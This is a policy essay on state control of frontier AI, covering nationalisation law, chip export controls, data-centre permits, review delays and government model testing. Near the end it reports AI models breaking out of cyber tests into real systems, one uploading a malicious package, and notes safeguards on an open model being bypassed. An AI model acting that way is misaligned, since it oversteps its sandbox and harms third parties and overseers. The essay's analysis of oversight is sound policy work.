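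Challenges to presidential orders based on *Youngstown* can still fail. Anthropic invoked the same principle against Trump's order to all federal agencies, and this was the one major claim the company lost before Judge Lin. She held that Anthropic had not shown that the president clearly lacked authority to tell agencies which software to stop using. Managing the government's own purchases is very different from seizing steel mills, as the president did in *Youngstown*.

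If AI progress became very fast, a government could also lose in court only after the period in which control mattered most. Truman held the steel mills for eight weeks before the Supreme Court made him return them. Lin suspended the measures against Anthropic 17 days after the company sued, but took more than five months to reach a final ruling. The D.C. Circuit left the designation challenged there in place while it considered the case.

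If Congress did authorise a takeover, the Fifth Amendment's takings clause would require the government to pay "just compensation", usually the market price, for any private property it took for public use. The Supreme Court has held that trade secrets can count as property, so the clause probably covers model weights and training methods as well as buildings and chips.

The Takings Clause requires the government to compensate owners for a takeover but doesn't forbid one, and the government can often take the property first and pay later. Buying Anthropic alone at its May valuation of $965 billion would cost about a seventh of what the federal government spends in a year. Regulation is much cheaper, because courts rarely order compensation when a rule limits how owners use their property but leaves them substantial use of it. A government that mainly wants control therefore has a strong financial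 reason to leave the shares in private hands, as Cheng and Katzke expect.

### Should the government own frontier AI?

The best-known prediction of something more drastic is Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series in which he expected the US government to have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He thought it absurd that officials would leave superintelligence to a San Francisco start-up. He argued that private companies can't protect their secrets from Chinese spies or manage a technology of such military importance. But he did not think the government had to buy the companies. They might work for it much as Lockheed Martin does, or merge more or less voluntarily into a joint project, so much of his forecast could come true without the government taking any private property.

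The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI, according to Hastings-Woodhouse. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* cites a draft bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn that mentions "potential nationalization" of superintelligent AI. The article treats this as contingency planning and, like Cheng and Katzke, predicts full nationalisation only as a last resort.

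The Cairo Review argues that four things could push Washington towards much tighter control: a model with plainly dangerous abilities, a major training run that officials learn about too late, military dependence on frontier models, or a Chinese breakthrough. The Pentagon dispute is an early example of military dependence. If a state's military can't fight without a model, the government will want to make sure no company can withhold it.

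Others want public ownership on principle. Spencer Ackerman, a national security journalist, called for it in October 2026. Ownership would give the government the final say, which would answer AFPI's complaint about a private veto over military operations. But it would also remove Anthropic's ability to refuse. If the government had owned the company in February, Hegseth could have ordered managers to drop both restrictions, and no contract negotiation would have alerted the public. Anyone who supports public ownership because they distrust companies with this technology has to explain how Congress, the courts or voters would restrain the officials who would control it instead.

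Lin found that the administration had used its purchasing power against a critic, which strengthens Thierer's objection that officials with stakes in AI companies could influence what models tell people. However, she could protect Anthropic's speech partly because it was a private company, and a state-owned lab would have a much weaker free-speech claim against the government.

Hastings-Woodhouse suggests how the government could centralise AGI development more safely, without taking a position on whether it should. Congress would create a board of technical experts with binding authority over important decisions, such as whether to train a new model. Staff could force a pause in an emergency and raise objections through a protected channel. These safeguards would offer little protection without legislation, because a president who created a board by executive order could abolish it the same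 way.

### Owning a company and running it

Ownership gives the government legal control of shares, buildings and model weights. To keep making progress, it also needs researchers who understand the training process, engineers who keep the data centres working, and managers who can decide which experiments deserve scarce compute. AI labs also depend on cloud providers, chip suppliers and energy contracts, so other firms could still control much of what the government needed after it took over a lab.

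After seizing the steel mills, Truman still needed the people who managed and worked in them. Sawyer had nobody to replace the managers, so he asked the presidents of the seized companies to keep running the mills for the government. When the Supreme Court returned the mills to their owners, the workers went on strike for 53 days.

AI researchers would be harder to replace than most steelworkers, and they could leave more easily. The Thirteenth Amendment bars forced labour, and California, where most of the leading labs are, doesn't enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. In 2023, a threat by OpenAI's staff to leave helped bring Altman back. AI workers also showed signs of solidarity across companies in the Anthropic case. Lin cites a brief in which 38 people working on AI at major companies warned that the government's actions would discourage professionals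 from debating the technology's dangers. Some of them would presumably object to working for a nationalised lab.

The Cairo Review argues that even in China, where the government has more power to force cooperation, a nationalised lab could fall behind if it lost its best researchers and answered mainly to bureaucrats, despite privileged access to state compute. In the United States, security rules could worsen the loss of researchers, because a secret project would probably require clearances, which foreign citizens usually can't get.

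The government could offer researchers high pay, plenty of compute and a sense of national purpose, as it did during the Manhattan Project. It could also use its allocation power to leave every private developer without enough chips for frontier research, so that people who wanted to do that work would have to join the government's project, move abroad or give it up. Export controls could stop some of them from taking what they knew to a foreign employer. These measures wouldn't make researchers work well, but they might keep enough of them for the project to continue.

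How much leverage researchers gain from being able to quit also depends on how much of the research people still do. In 2026, a government that took over a lab and lost its staff might be left with a very good model that it couldn't improve. If AI systems later do most AI research, whoever has the weights and the compute could replace many of the staff who left. A government that took over a lab would then be much better able to run it, and staff would lose one of their best means of resisting both the company's leaders and the state.

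## Control of chips, data centres and electricity

The equipment for training and running AI models is much easier to control than the models themselves, which anyone with access can copy. Frontier AI companies need hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, large buildings to house them and as much electricity as a city. Nearly all of this is on some government's territory.

Chips are also scarce. CNAS (2026), a Washington defence think tank, argues that chip production now limits how fast companies can add compute, because suppliers need years to build new factories. It concludes that the shortage gives the United States more leverage and more reason to care where each chip goes.

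Rapid growth in computing capacity strengthens this leverage. The world's AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. If that continues, a company that can't buy any more chips will have less than a third of its present share of world compute after one year and less than a tenth after two. A government can therefore weaken a developer by stopping chip deliveries, without seizing anything.

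### The chip supply chain

An AI chip passes through several countries before it reaches a data centre, and for most steps only a few companies can do the work.

| Step | Main suppliers | Governments that can interrupt it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design and design software | Nvidia, AMD, Google; Synopsys and Cadence for software | United States |
| Machines that print circuits on silicon | ASML, with mirrors from Zeiss | Netherlands, Germany, United States |
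| Other chipmaking tools | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, Tokyo Electron | United States, Japan |
| Materials | Japanese makers of wafers and coatings; Chinese refiners of gallium and rare earths | Japan, China |
| Manufacture of the processor | TSMC | Taiwan, and the United States for TSMC's Arizona plants |
| High-bandwidth memory, which feeds the processor data | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea, United States |
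| Packaging, which joins processor and memory | Mostly TSMC | Taiwan |
| Assembly into servers | Foxconn, Quanta and other Taiwanese companies | Taiwan and the countries with the factories |

Chip production is most concentrated at the printing stage, where only ASML sells the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. In 2019, under American pressure, the Dutch government declined to renew ASML's licence to ship one to China, although both the company and the Chinese government wanted the sale. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, still has to rely on older manufacturing processes.

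The United States can interrupt more steps in chip production than its own companies carry out. Under its foreign direct product rule, it claims authority over chips made abroad with American technology, which every leading chip factory uses. But no country in the table can make an advanced AI chip alone, so a government that cuts off others risks losing something it needs.

### US export controls from 2022 to 2026

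On October 7, 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted exports to China of advanced chips and the tools for making them. Nvidia then designed slower chips that it could sell there. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the rules to those chips. From November 2023, Chinese companies also needed licences for their operations in other countries. In December 2024, the bureau added high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking tools to the controls.

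The Biden administration's last major step was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. The Trump administration decided in May not to enforce it, after protests from industry and allied governments.

The Trump administration also changed course on China. In April 2025, it stopped sales to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules, and in July it agreed to allow them again. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that Lutnick said China would not otherwise have resumed shipments of critical materials. If that is right, China used its place in the supply chain to get an American decision reversed. In September, the bureau extended its restrictions to companies owned by firms on its blacklists, but in November it suspended that rule for a year as part of a trade truce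 with China.

In January 2026, the bureau loosened the rules further. Its default had been to refuse licences to sell certain chips to China, including Nvidia's H200, but it now promised to consider applications case by case. The conditions, published in the Federal Register, included a cap on shipments to China at half the volume of the same product sold for use in the United States. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce at home until at least 2028.

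The government then tightened the rules again. In May 2026, the bureau reminded exporters that Chinese companies still needed licences outside China, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains. A much broader rule took effect on November 19. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes its main parts:

- Exporters need a licence to supply chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will provide significant compute to companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo. About 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips would reach the threshold, and linked data centres count as one.
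- Data centres that already provide this much compute to such companies have 90 days to get a licence.
- Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, with an exception for American companies operating there.
- The AI Diffusion Rule is formally gone, including its controls on model weights.

The controls had a gap because users in China could rent computers abroad, so the chips never entered the country. The new rule closes much of this gap by regulating what data centres do with the chips. It gives the government a firmer legal basis than it had in June, when it treated access to Anthropic's models as an export. The rule is too new for anyone to have measured its effects.

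These reversals show that the government struggled to keep to one policy long enough to find out whether it worked. It still had power over American chip companies, since Nvidia lost sales when officials closed a market and gained them when officials reopened it.

### What the controls have achieved

The best measurements are of how much compute China has. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied one of China's largest AI data centres for the research group Epoch AI. They counted the cooling units in commercial satellite images and used the count to estimate how much power the buildings could supply to computers, since servers turn almost all their electricity into heat. They then used Huawei's chip sales to infer which chips were probably inside.

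Cottier and Bye estimate that the Horinger site has a capacity equivalent to 81,000 H100 chips, with a 90 percent interval from 36,000 to 141,000. The central estimate is about 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world, and even the top of the range is only about an eighth. They searched for other large Chinese sites and found only two that were likely to match Horinger or slightly exceed it.

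Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei's total chip production also provides only about one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia's. They expect Huawei to improve substantially by 2030 but not catch up, because export controls restrict its access to what it needs most.

Export controls can't explain the whole difference. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* points out that Chinese AI companies also have less money. Alibaba plans to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. But a shortage of money can't explain why Huawei relies on older manufacturing processes or has too little high-bandwidth memory. Huawei also has enough customers. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reports that it put foreign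 sales aside because it couldn't meet demand at home.

DeepSeek provides evidence of how the controls slow companies down and how companies adapt. SemiAnalysis reported that using Huawei chips had delayed the training of one of DeepSeek's models, and that most of DeepSeek's traffic still ran on Western hardware. But in December 2026, DeepSeek said that Huawei's newer Ascend 950 chips were handling substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model. Answering users' questions is easier to move to new chips than training a frontier model, which requires thousands of chips to work together for months. But Meituan, a Chinese delivery and technology company, says it trained a one-trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines whether Meituan's claim is technically plausible.

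China could also get more from its compute by concentrating it. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* argues that success in AI depends on how much compute a single project has. It estimates that Google, probably the American company with the most compute, has only about 15 percent of the world's advanced capacity, and DeepSeek barely 1 percent. A government that pooled many companies' chips could therefore create a strong competitor from a much smaller national total. Pooling would also be a form of state control, but it would reduce what the United States gains from export controls.

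### Smuggling

Smugglers have weakened the controls, but nobody has published a reliable count of how many smuggled chips reached China. On December 3, 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed people were smuggling computers containing the company's chips into China. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that this was the first time he had acknowledged it. Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with the law.

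Much of the hearing concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips and that senators suspected of diverting them to China. Huang had an undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive whom some suspect of ties to Chinese intelligence. Huang (2026) said in his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang*, that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips and had never given the former executive confidential information. The accusations remain unproven.

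Huang's testimony is strong evidence that smuggling happens, since Nvidia had an interest in denying it, but it doesn't show how much happens. The company has developed software to help detect diverted chips and created the post of chief compliance officer, but Huang said no company could stop smuggling alone.

The controls can still work if some smuggling occurs. Epoch AI estimated that in 2028, even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as China could supply, it would produce only about 11 percent as much computing power as Nvidia. Smuggling finished Nvidia servers would help more per chip, but each large AI data centre needs tens of thousands of them, along with spare parts and a big power supply. A small military project would be much easier to supply this way than a national AI industry.

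Members of Congress also suspect that the government enforced its own rules badly. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that House Democrats asked for records on whether officials had mishandled the Megaspeed investigation. The Senate committee authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he refused to testify. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). This is unusual for a Commerce Department regulation and suggests that other parts of the government had taken charge of chip policy.

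### Huang's resignation and return

Huang resigned as chief executive in November 2026 after reports about his personal conduct, including the relationship with the former Megaspeed executive. Nvidia reinstated him less than two weeks later, on November 23. The board said his return posed no national security risk, citing input from the US government, and Trump claimed credit.

*Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports Huang's testimony that Trump called him twice while he was out of the job. Vice President JD Vance had also offered to have officials reassure the board about Huang's return. The White House therefore involved itself in choosing the head of the world's most important chip company, and the board wanted the White House's views on security before deciding.

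However, this doesn't show that the government could have imposed a chief executive on Nvidia. Nobody has reported that the board opposed Huang's return, or that officials threatened the company. The directors may have wanted him back anyway, since he co-founded Nvidia and had led it for 33 years. By the test of decisiveness, the episode would be strong evidence only if the board had wanted someone else and the government had changed the board's mind.

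The White House's efforts could also mean that it depended on Nvidia and thought the company would do worse without Huang. But officials didn't protect Nvidia's sales. The November export rule took effect four days before Huang returned. *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes the *Wall Street Journal*, which called the rule a sign that the scandal was influencing policy. The rule is better evidence of state power than Huang's return, because it restricted what Nvidia could sell no matter who ran the company.

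### Who can refuse a data centre

American companies have most of the chips they need but increasingly struggle to find sites with enough power to run them. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects the largest US technology companies to spend about $670 billion on compute in 2026, and warns that limited grid capacity, permits and political opposition are getting in the way. China has the opposite problem, as at Horinger, where Huawei has plenty of energy but too few good chips. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes how building power plants on an enormous scale could help China narrow the gap with the United States.

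In the United States, cities and counties control land use, states issue most air and water permits, and utilities connect sites to the grid. Any of them can delay or stop a data centre. In July 2026, New York became the first state to impose a statewide moratorium on new hyperscale data centres, covering projects that need more than 50 megawatts. Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026) notes that data centres and other large users had been seeking grid connections for more than 12 gigawatts in the state. Maine's legislature passed a moratorium earlier that year, but the governor vetoed it.

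Opposition to data centres spread quickly. *Data Centers on the Ballot* (Montminy, 2026) reports that on November 3, voters in ten states chose to limit data centres in 40 of 41 local measures. Some of these votes were only advisory. *Can California Pass A Data Center Moratorium?* (Lansing, 2026) cites a tracker that had counted 28 local restrictions by December 2025 and nearly 600 a year later.

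Texas matters most because about a quarter of the country's planned AI infrastructure is due to go there. *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (Bickerton, 2026) reports that Governor Greg Abbott told the state's environmental agency in September to stop issuing permits to data centre projects until developers had completed audits of their power and water use. A year earlier he had called Texas the epicentre of AI development. He then lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, who promised to halt new permits until the legislature passed protections for residents.

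Elon Musk spent at least $474 million supporting Republicans in the 2026 elections, including $224 million in Texas, where his AI company was looking for sites. His spending did not prevent the permit halt or Abbott's defeat. These outcomes are better evidence of political power over AI companies than an agreement the companies signed willingly. However, voters had many other reasons to choose Hinojosa, and she has not yet carried out her promise.

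A state can refuse a new site, but the company can build in a neighbouring state or abroad, and most of these measures leave existing data centres running. Local opponents mostly want to protect their water supply and keep their electricity bills down, so they may drop their objections if a company pays enough. Only national action could slow construction across the whole country. Lansing expects the next Congress to debate a moratorium.

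National governments have refused data centres before. Singapore stopped approving new ones in 2019 and resumed in 2022 with limits on numbers and energy use. The Dutch government paused permits for most very large data centres for nine months in 2022. Both governments wanted to save land and electricity, and neither had to overcome opposition from a domestic AI industry.

Companies can avoid the wait for a grid connection by building their own power plants. Musk's AI company ran gas turbines at its data centre in Memphis for months before the county approved a permit for 15 of them in July 2025. A company with its own plant doesn't need the utility's agreement, but it still needs land, fuel, turbines from one of a few manufacturers and an air pollution permit. The Memphis case suggests that permits give governments control only if officials are willing to enforce them against companies that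 run equipment before they have approval.

### Strikes on data centres in the Gulf

In early March 2026, during the first days of the Iran war, drones hit several Amazon Web Services data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Amazon confirmed the damage. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had attacked Amazon because it supported the US military, according to *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026).

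Six months later, Amazon said it couldn't recover data stored only in one of its three UAE zones, and its Bahrain region was effectively offline. Most customers had moved their work elsewhere by restoring backups or copying data that was still accessible. Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026) argues that the United States had made hosting these sites a test of loyalty for Gulf states, and then put the sites to military use.

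Iran had no legal authority over Amazon and no frontier AI company of its own, but it could destroy compute in another country with drones. This gave it no control over what Amazon did with its other data centres. Chips for training frontier models are much harder to replace than ordinary cloud storage, so strikes on a frontier AI company's main site could set the company back further.

The strikes also changed where companies will build. The UAE had planned a five-gigawatt AI campus covering ten square miles near Abu Dhabi. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) reports that it now plans a network of smaller, hardened sites. Iran's security chief has since threatened to attack US-owned data centres in the region if the war resumes, according to CircleID's *Iran Threatens US-Owned Data Centers in the Middle East if War Resumes*. Sites in the United States look safer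 by comparison, and if American companies build there, more of their compute would stay within the US government's reach.

### How governments' control could weaken

Developers keep finding ways to do more with each chip. SemiAnalysis describes how Chinese companies adapted to a shortage of chips by serving more users at once and splitting the steps of answering a question between machines. These methods don't necessarily help anyone catch the leaders, because companies with more chips can copy them. But they reduce the compute needed for any given capability, so a government trying to restrict that capability has to control ever smaller numbers of chips.

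China will also make more of its own chips. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, but only 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, it expects Nvidia's computing power per gigabyte of memory to grow from nearly three times Huawei's to nine times. Huawei plans to overcome that disadvantage by stacking circuits on top of one another, but its first AI chip built this way isn't due until 2030. The controls are therefore likely to matter for several more years, though they also give China a strong reason to replace every foreign supplier it can.

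Dispersed data centres are harder to find and bomb than a single campus. The November rule counts linked sites together for this reason, but an inspector still has to know they are linked. Companies could also put compute on ships or in orbit, but they would still have to buy the chips, and they would need a launch licence to send data centres up from the United States.

Governments may be reluctant to use their power because they benefit from spending on data centres. The Carnegie Endowment expects this spending to reach $670 billion, about 2 percent of US GDP, and the country would lose much of it if a president stopped construction. In August 2025, Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales to China. Officials who come to rely on income from controlled exports may hesitate to block them. Taxing compute, as some economists propose, would create a similar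 incentive.

The biggest change would come if AI systems and robots could build chip factories and power plants by themselves. ASML and TSMC are hard to replace mainly because they spent decades learning extremely difficult manufacturing methods. AI that could work out the same methods, or find easier ones, would let other countries and companies build their own supply chains. The United States would then gain much less from controlling exports of chips and chipmaking tools.

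Control over territory would probably last longer. Robots would still need land, metals and energy, and satellites could see the power plants that robots built. The first automated factories would also depend on today's chips and tools, so for a time governments could decide who was allowed to build these factories.

After that, permits would matter only if the government could still enforce them. In Cotra's scenario, the police and military depend on the leading company's AI, so they might be unable to close a site that the company wanted to keep open. Construction could also become too fast for officials to respond. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that buildings at the site have taken about two years on average from the first work on the shell to full operation. If robots could finish one in a few weeks, it would be running before a government could complete an investigation that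 took months.

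## Whether governments can see and act fast enough

AI companies already replace their best models much faster than anyone can build a data centre. Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on November 18, 2026, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). OpenAI was rolling out GPT-6 Astra by September 3 (Ruberry, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*, 2026), and 75 days later it published a safety report on the next version, the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 twelve weeks after Fable 5, and Fable 5.2 about ten weeks after that.

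Release dates make progress look faster than it is. Neon scored only one point higher than Google's previous model on Artificial Analysis's index, and its main attraction was a lower price. Officials who had tested the earlier model would not have needed to start testing from scratch.

Laws take far longer. The European Commission proposed the EU AI Act in April 2021, but could not fine developers of general-purpose models under it until August 2026. California was quicker with SB 53, a law on frontier AI safety that took effect a year after a state senator introduced it in January 2025. Most of the SAFE AI Act, a bill before Congress, would take effect 18 months after passage. At OpenAI's recent pace, a single company could release seven flagship models in that time.

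Officials can act much sooner under an existing law, as they did against Fable 5 in June using powers Congress granted in 2018. Slow legislation is therefore most dangerous where no agency has suitable powers yet.

### How long a lead lasts

A government that restricts one model also has to worry about others with the same abilities. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares the release date of each major open-weight model with that of the first public closed model with the same score. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on November 4, 64 days after Fable 5.1 had reached its level. On December 3 it was still the best open-weight model, and the lag had grown to 93 days. Other major open-weight models lagged at release by between 71 days, for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and 175 days, for Amazon's Ergo.

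Other measurements give longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average of four months for early 2026. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to public tests, so the private tests probably measure the gap better.

The estimates for cybersecurity are closer together. In October, Lee and Barry (2026) compared the Chinese model GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models for Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested earlier open-weight models that summer and put them 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025, in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

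A 30-day government review would have delayed the sale of Fable 5.1 until October 1. If Kimi K3.1 Pro, an equally capable model that people can download, had still come out on November 4, Fable 5.1's lead would have shrunk from 64 days to 34. The 90-day review in an earlier draft of Trump's executive order would have eliminated that lead, putting Fable 5.1 on sale 26 days after Kimi K3.1 Pro came out.

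The same subtraction works for longer delays and for the larger lead in cybersecurity.

| Delay | General ability (64-day lead) | Cybersecurity (lead of 6 to 7 months) |
|---|---|---|
| 30-day review | 34 days left | 5 to 6 months left |
| 90-day review | Lead ended 26 days earlier | 3 to 4 months left |
| One year, as for SB 53 | Lead ended 10 months earlier | Lead ended 5 to 6 months earlier |
| 18 months, as in the SAFE AI Act | Lead ended 16 months earlier | Lead ended 11 to 12 months earlier |

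This calculation assumes that the open-weight developer's schedule doesn't depend on when the closed model comes out. If the developer trains its model partly on the closed model's answers, delaying the closed model also delays the open-weight one, and the closed model keeps more of its lead. Raschka also warns that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models. A company that finishes a model months before its planned launch could fit in a review without delaying the launch.

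A review is meant to give warning, not to protect a company's lead. AISI treats the lag as time for defenders to prepare before attackers can get the same abilities without safeguards. If officials had reviewed Fable 5.1 in the month before it launched, they would have had 94 days' warning before Kimi K3.1 Pro matched it, so a short review can be very useful even if officials approve every model they see.

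Anthropic created a similar warning period in April by giving Claude Mythos Preview only to selected defenders. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. But about five months later, GLM-5.3 could also build complete attacks by itself. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time.

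Anthropic competes with GLM-5.3's developer, so it has an interest in making the model look dangerous, but Epoch AI found something similar. GLM-5.3 created working attacks from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users, for roughly $1,000 each.

In June, the Risky Business newsletter's *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argued that progress in open-weight models made restrictions on one closed model largely pointless. That goes too far if a delay of a few months lets defenders fix thousands of flaws. But the US government can't make a Chinese developer wait for a review, and it has been reluctant to restrict open-weight models at home. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), Washington debated banning them in the summer and decided against it.

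### What government testers can see

The US government's main testing office for AI, called CAISI until this autumn, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) gives its budget as $10 million a year, about one-eighth of AISI's. The Carnegie Endowment estimates that the largest American technology companies spend $10 million on compute roughly every eight minutes. Testing a model is much cheaper than building one, but the center has to compete with these companies for the same experts.

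The center has also had trouble keeping a director. In April, officials hired one and fired him within days. The next director resigned in July after three months (Bennet 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). The head of the center's parent institute has run it since. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that this could lead officials to soften findings that embarrass the industry, while others hope it will bring the center more money and attention.

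Congress could make the center's position more secure by establishing it in law and authorising its funding. The House Science Committee advanced a bill to do this in June, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). In August, members of Congress started asking why the center had stopped publishing its reports on AI systems. It did publish an assessment of GLM-5.3 on September 17, but anyone could download that model, so the center didn't need a company's permission to test it.

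AISI publishes much more about closed models. In one of its tests, a model has to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) describes the results AISI reported on December 1 from its hardest network. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 11 times before an unrelated fault stopped the last run, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

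These tests were quite favourable to the attacker, since AISI switched off the models' safeguards and the network had no active defenders. Still, they show that a government institute can measure a dangerous ability in detail. The public saw the results two weeks after GPT-6.2 Astra came out and almost three months after GPT-6 Astra did. AISI may have warned ministers or OpenAI earlier. But it has no legal power to demand access to a closed model, so it can test one only if the developer agrees.

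Governments also rely on companies to help design tests. In October, the data company Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark of 600 questions on chemistry that people could use for good or harm. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that the US center chose the subject and Scale provided the expertise in building tests. Scale ran about 30 frontier models on it and found that they usually answered even when they recognised a possible danger.

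DualChem is the first benchmark from a partnership announced 20 months earlier, in February 2025. Scale says it could easily build more and let the government test models in any field it cares about. But Meta, which trains its own AI models, bought 49 percent of Scale in 2025. A government that leaves most of its testing to such a supplier would have to check that the supplier's owners don't influence the results.

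The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) points out that in the classified review under Trump's executive order, the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch mistakes. The paper recommends giving part of the work to federally funded research centres that already have secure facilities and don't take money from AI developers.

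Officials know least about models that companies use only for their own work. The executive order puts no conditions on that use. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* has a section on OpenAI's internal use of its new models, but OpenAI wrote that section itself and published it when it released the models. Under SB 53, the largest developers must summarize for California how they assess catastrophic risks from internal use. The state still depends on the developers to look for those risks and describe them honestly.

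*Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) argues that a regulator can require transparency without being able to tell whether a system is transparent. This is the main problem with a reporting law for models used inside companies. An inspector would need access to the models and to logs of what they did, and enough skill to notice what was missing. If AI starts to speed up AI research sharply, this will probably happen first inside a company, where governments now see very little.

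### When models broke out of their tests

The break-ins of 2026 tested how quickly governments find out that something has gone wrong. After OpenAI's models compromised part of Hugging Face in July, other developers acknowledged similar incidents. Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

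Anthropic's September review, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, concluded that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and ignored signs that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt to hide what they had done. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

Most of what the public knows about these cases comes from the companies responsible. UK government testers reported a separate incident involving a Claude model, which shows that officials can uncover such problems when they run their own tests. But if a company did not disclose a similar accident, outsiders might never learn of it unless the victim found the intrusion and traced it.

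Governments did fairly little in response. European officials at least had OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face incident and a formal channel for learning more. In the United States, Trump asked the leading companies in September for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pledge. According to ABC News, the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance.

This response was much weaker than the one in June, when the Commerce Department took Fable 5 off the market because researchers had got around some of its safeguards. Nobody has reported a similar order after models broke into companies. Officials may have thought the developers were already fixing the problem. They may also have lacked a suitable power, since export controls are a poor tool for making a company run its tests more safely.

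### Who slowed development in 2026

Companies made the clearest decisions to slow down. OpenAI paused GPT-6 Astra in August because the model had triggered safety protocols, then released it about a month later with a warning about its hacking abilities (Fadilpašić, 2026, *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*). On August 18, OpenAI also announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. In late September, it decided not to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (CBS News, 2026, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*).

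In its broadest pause, from September 20 to October 1, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI said a central system could now stop a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. A government official who wanted to stop the same job would have to contact OpenAI and rely on its staff to give the order.

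On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Smaller research projects continued. Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay.

The delay probably won't change much by itself. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Competitors keep working, and Anthropic can use the time for research that makes the later training run more productive. A government that wanted a substantial slowdown would need several companies to stop at once, and probably for much longer.

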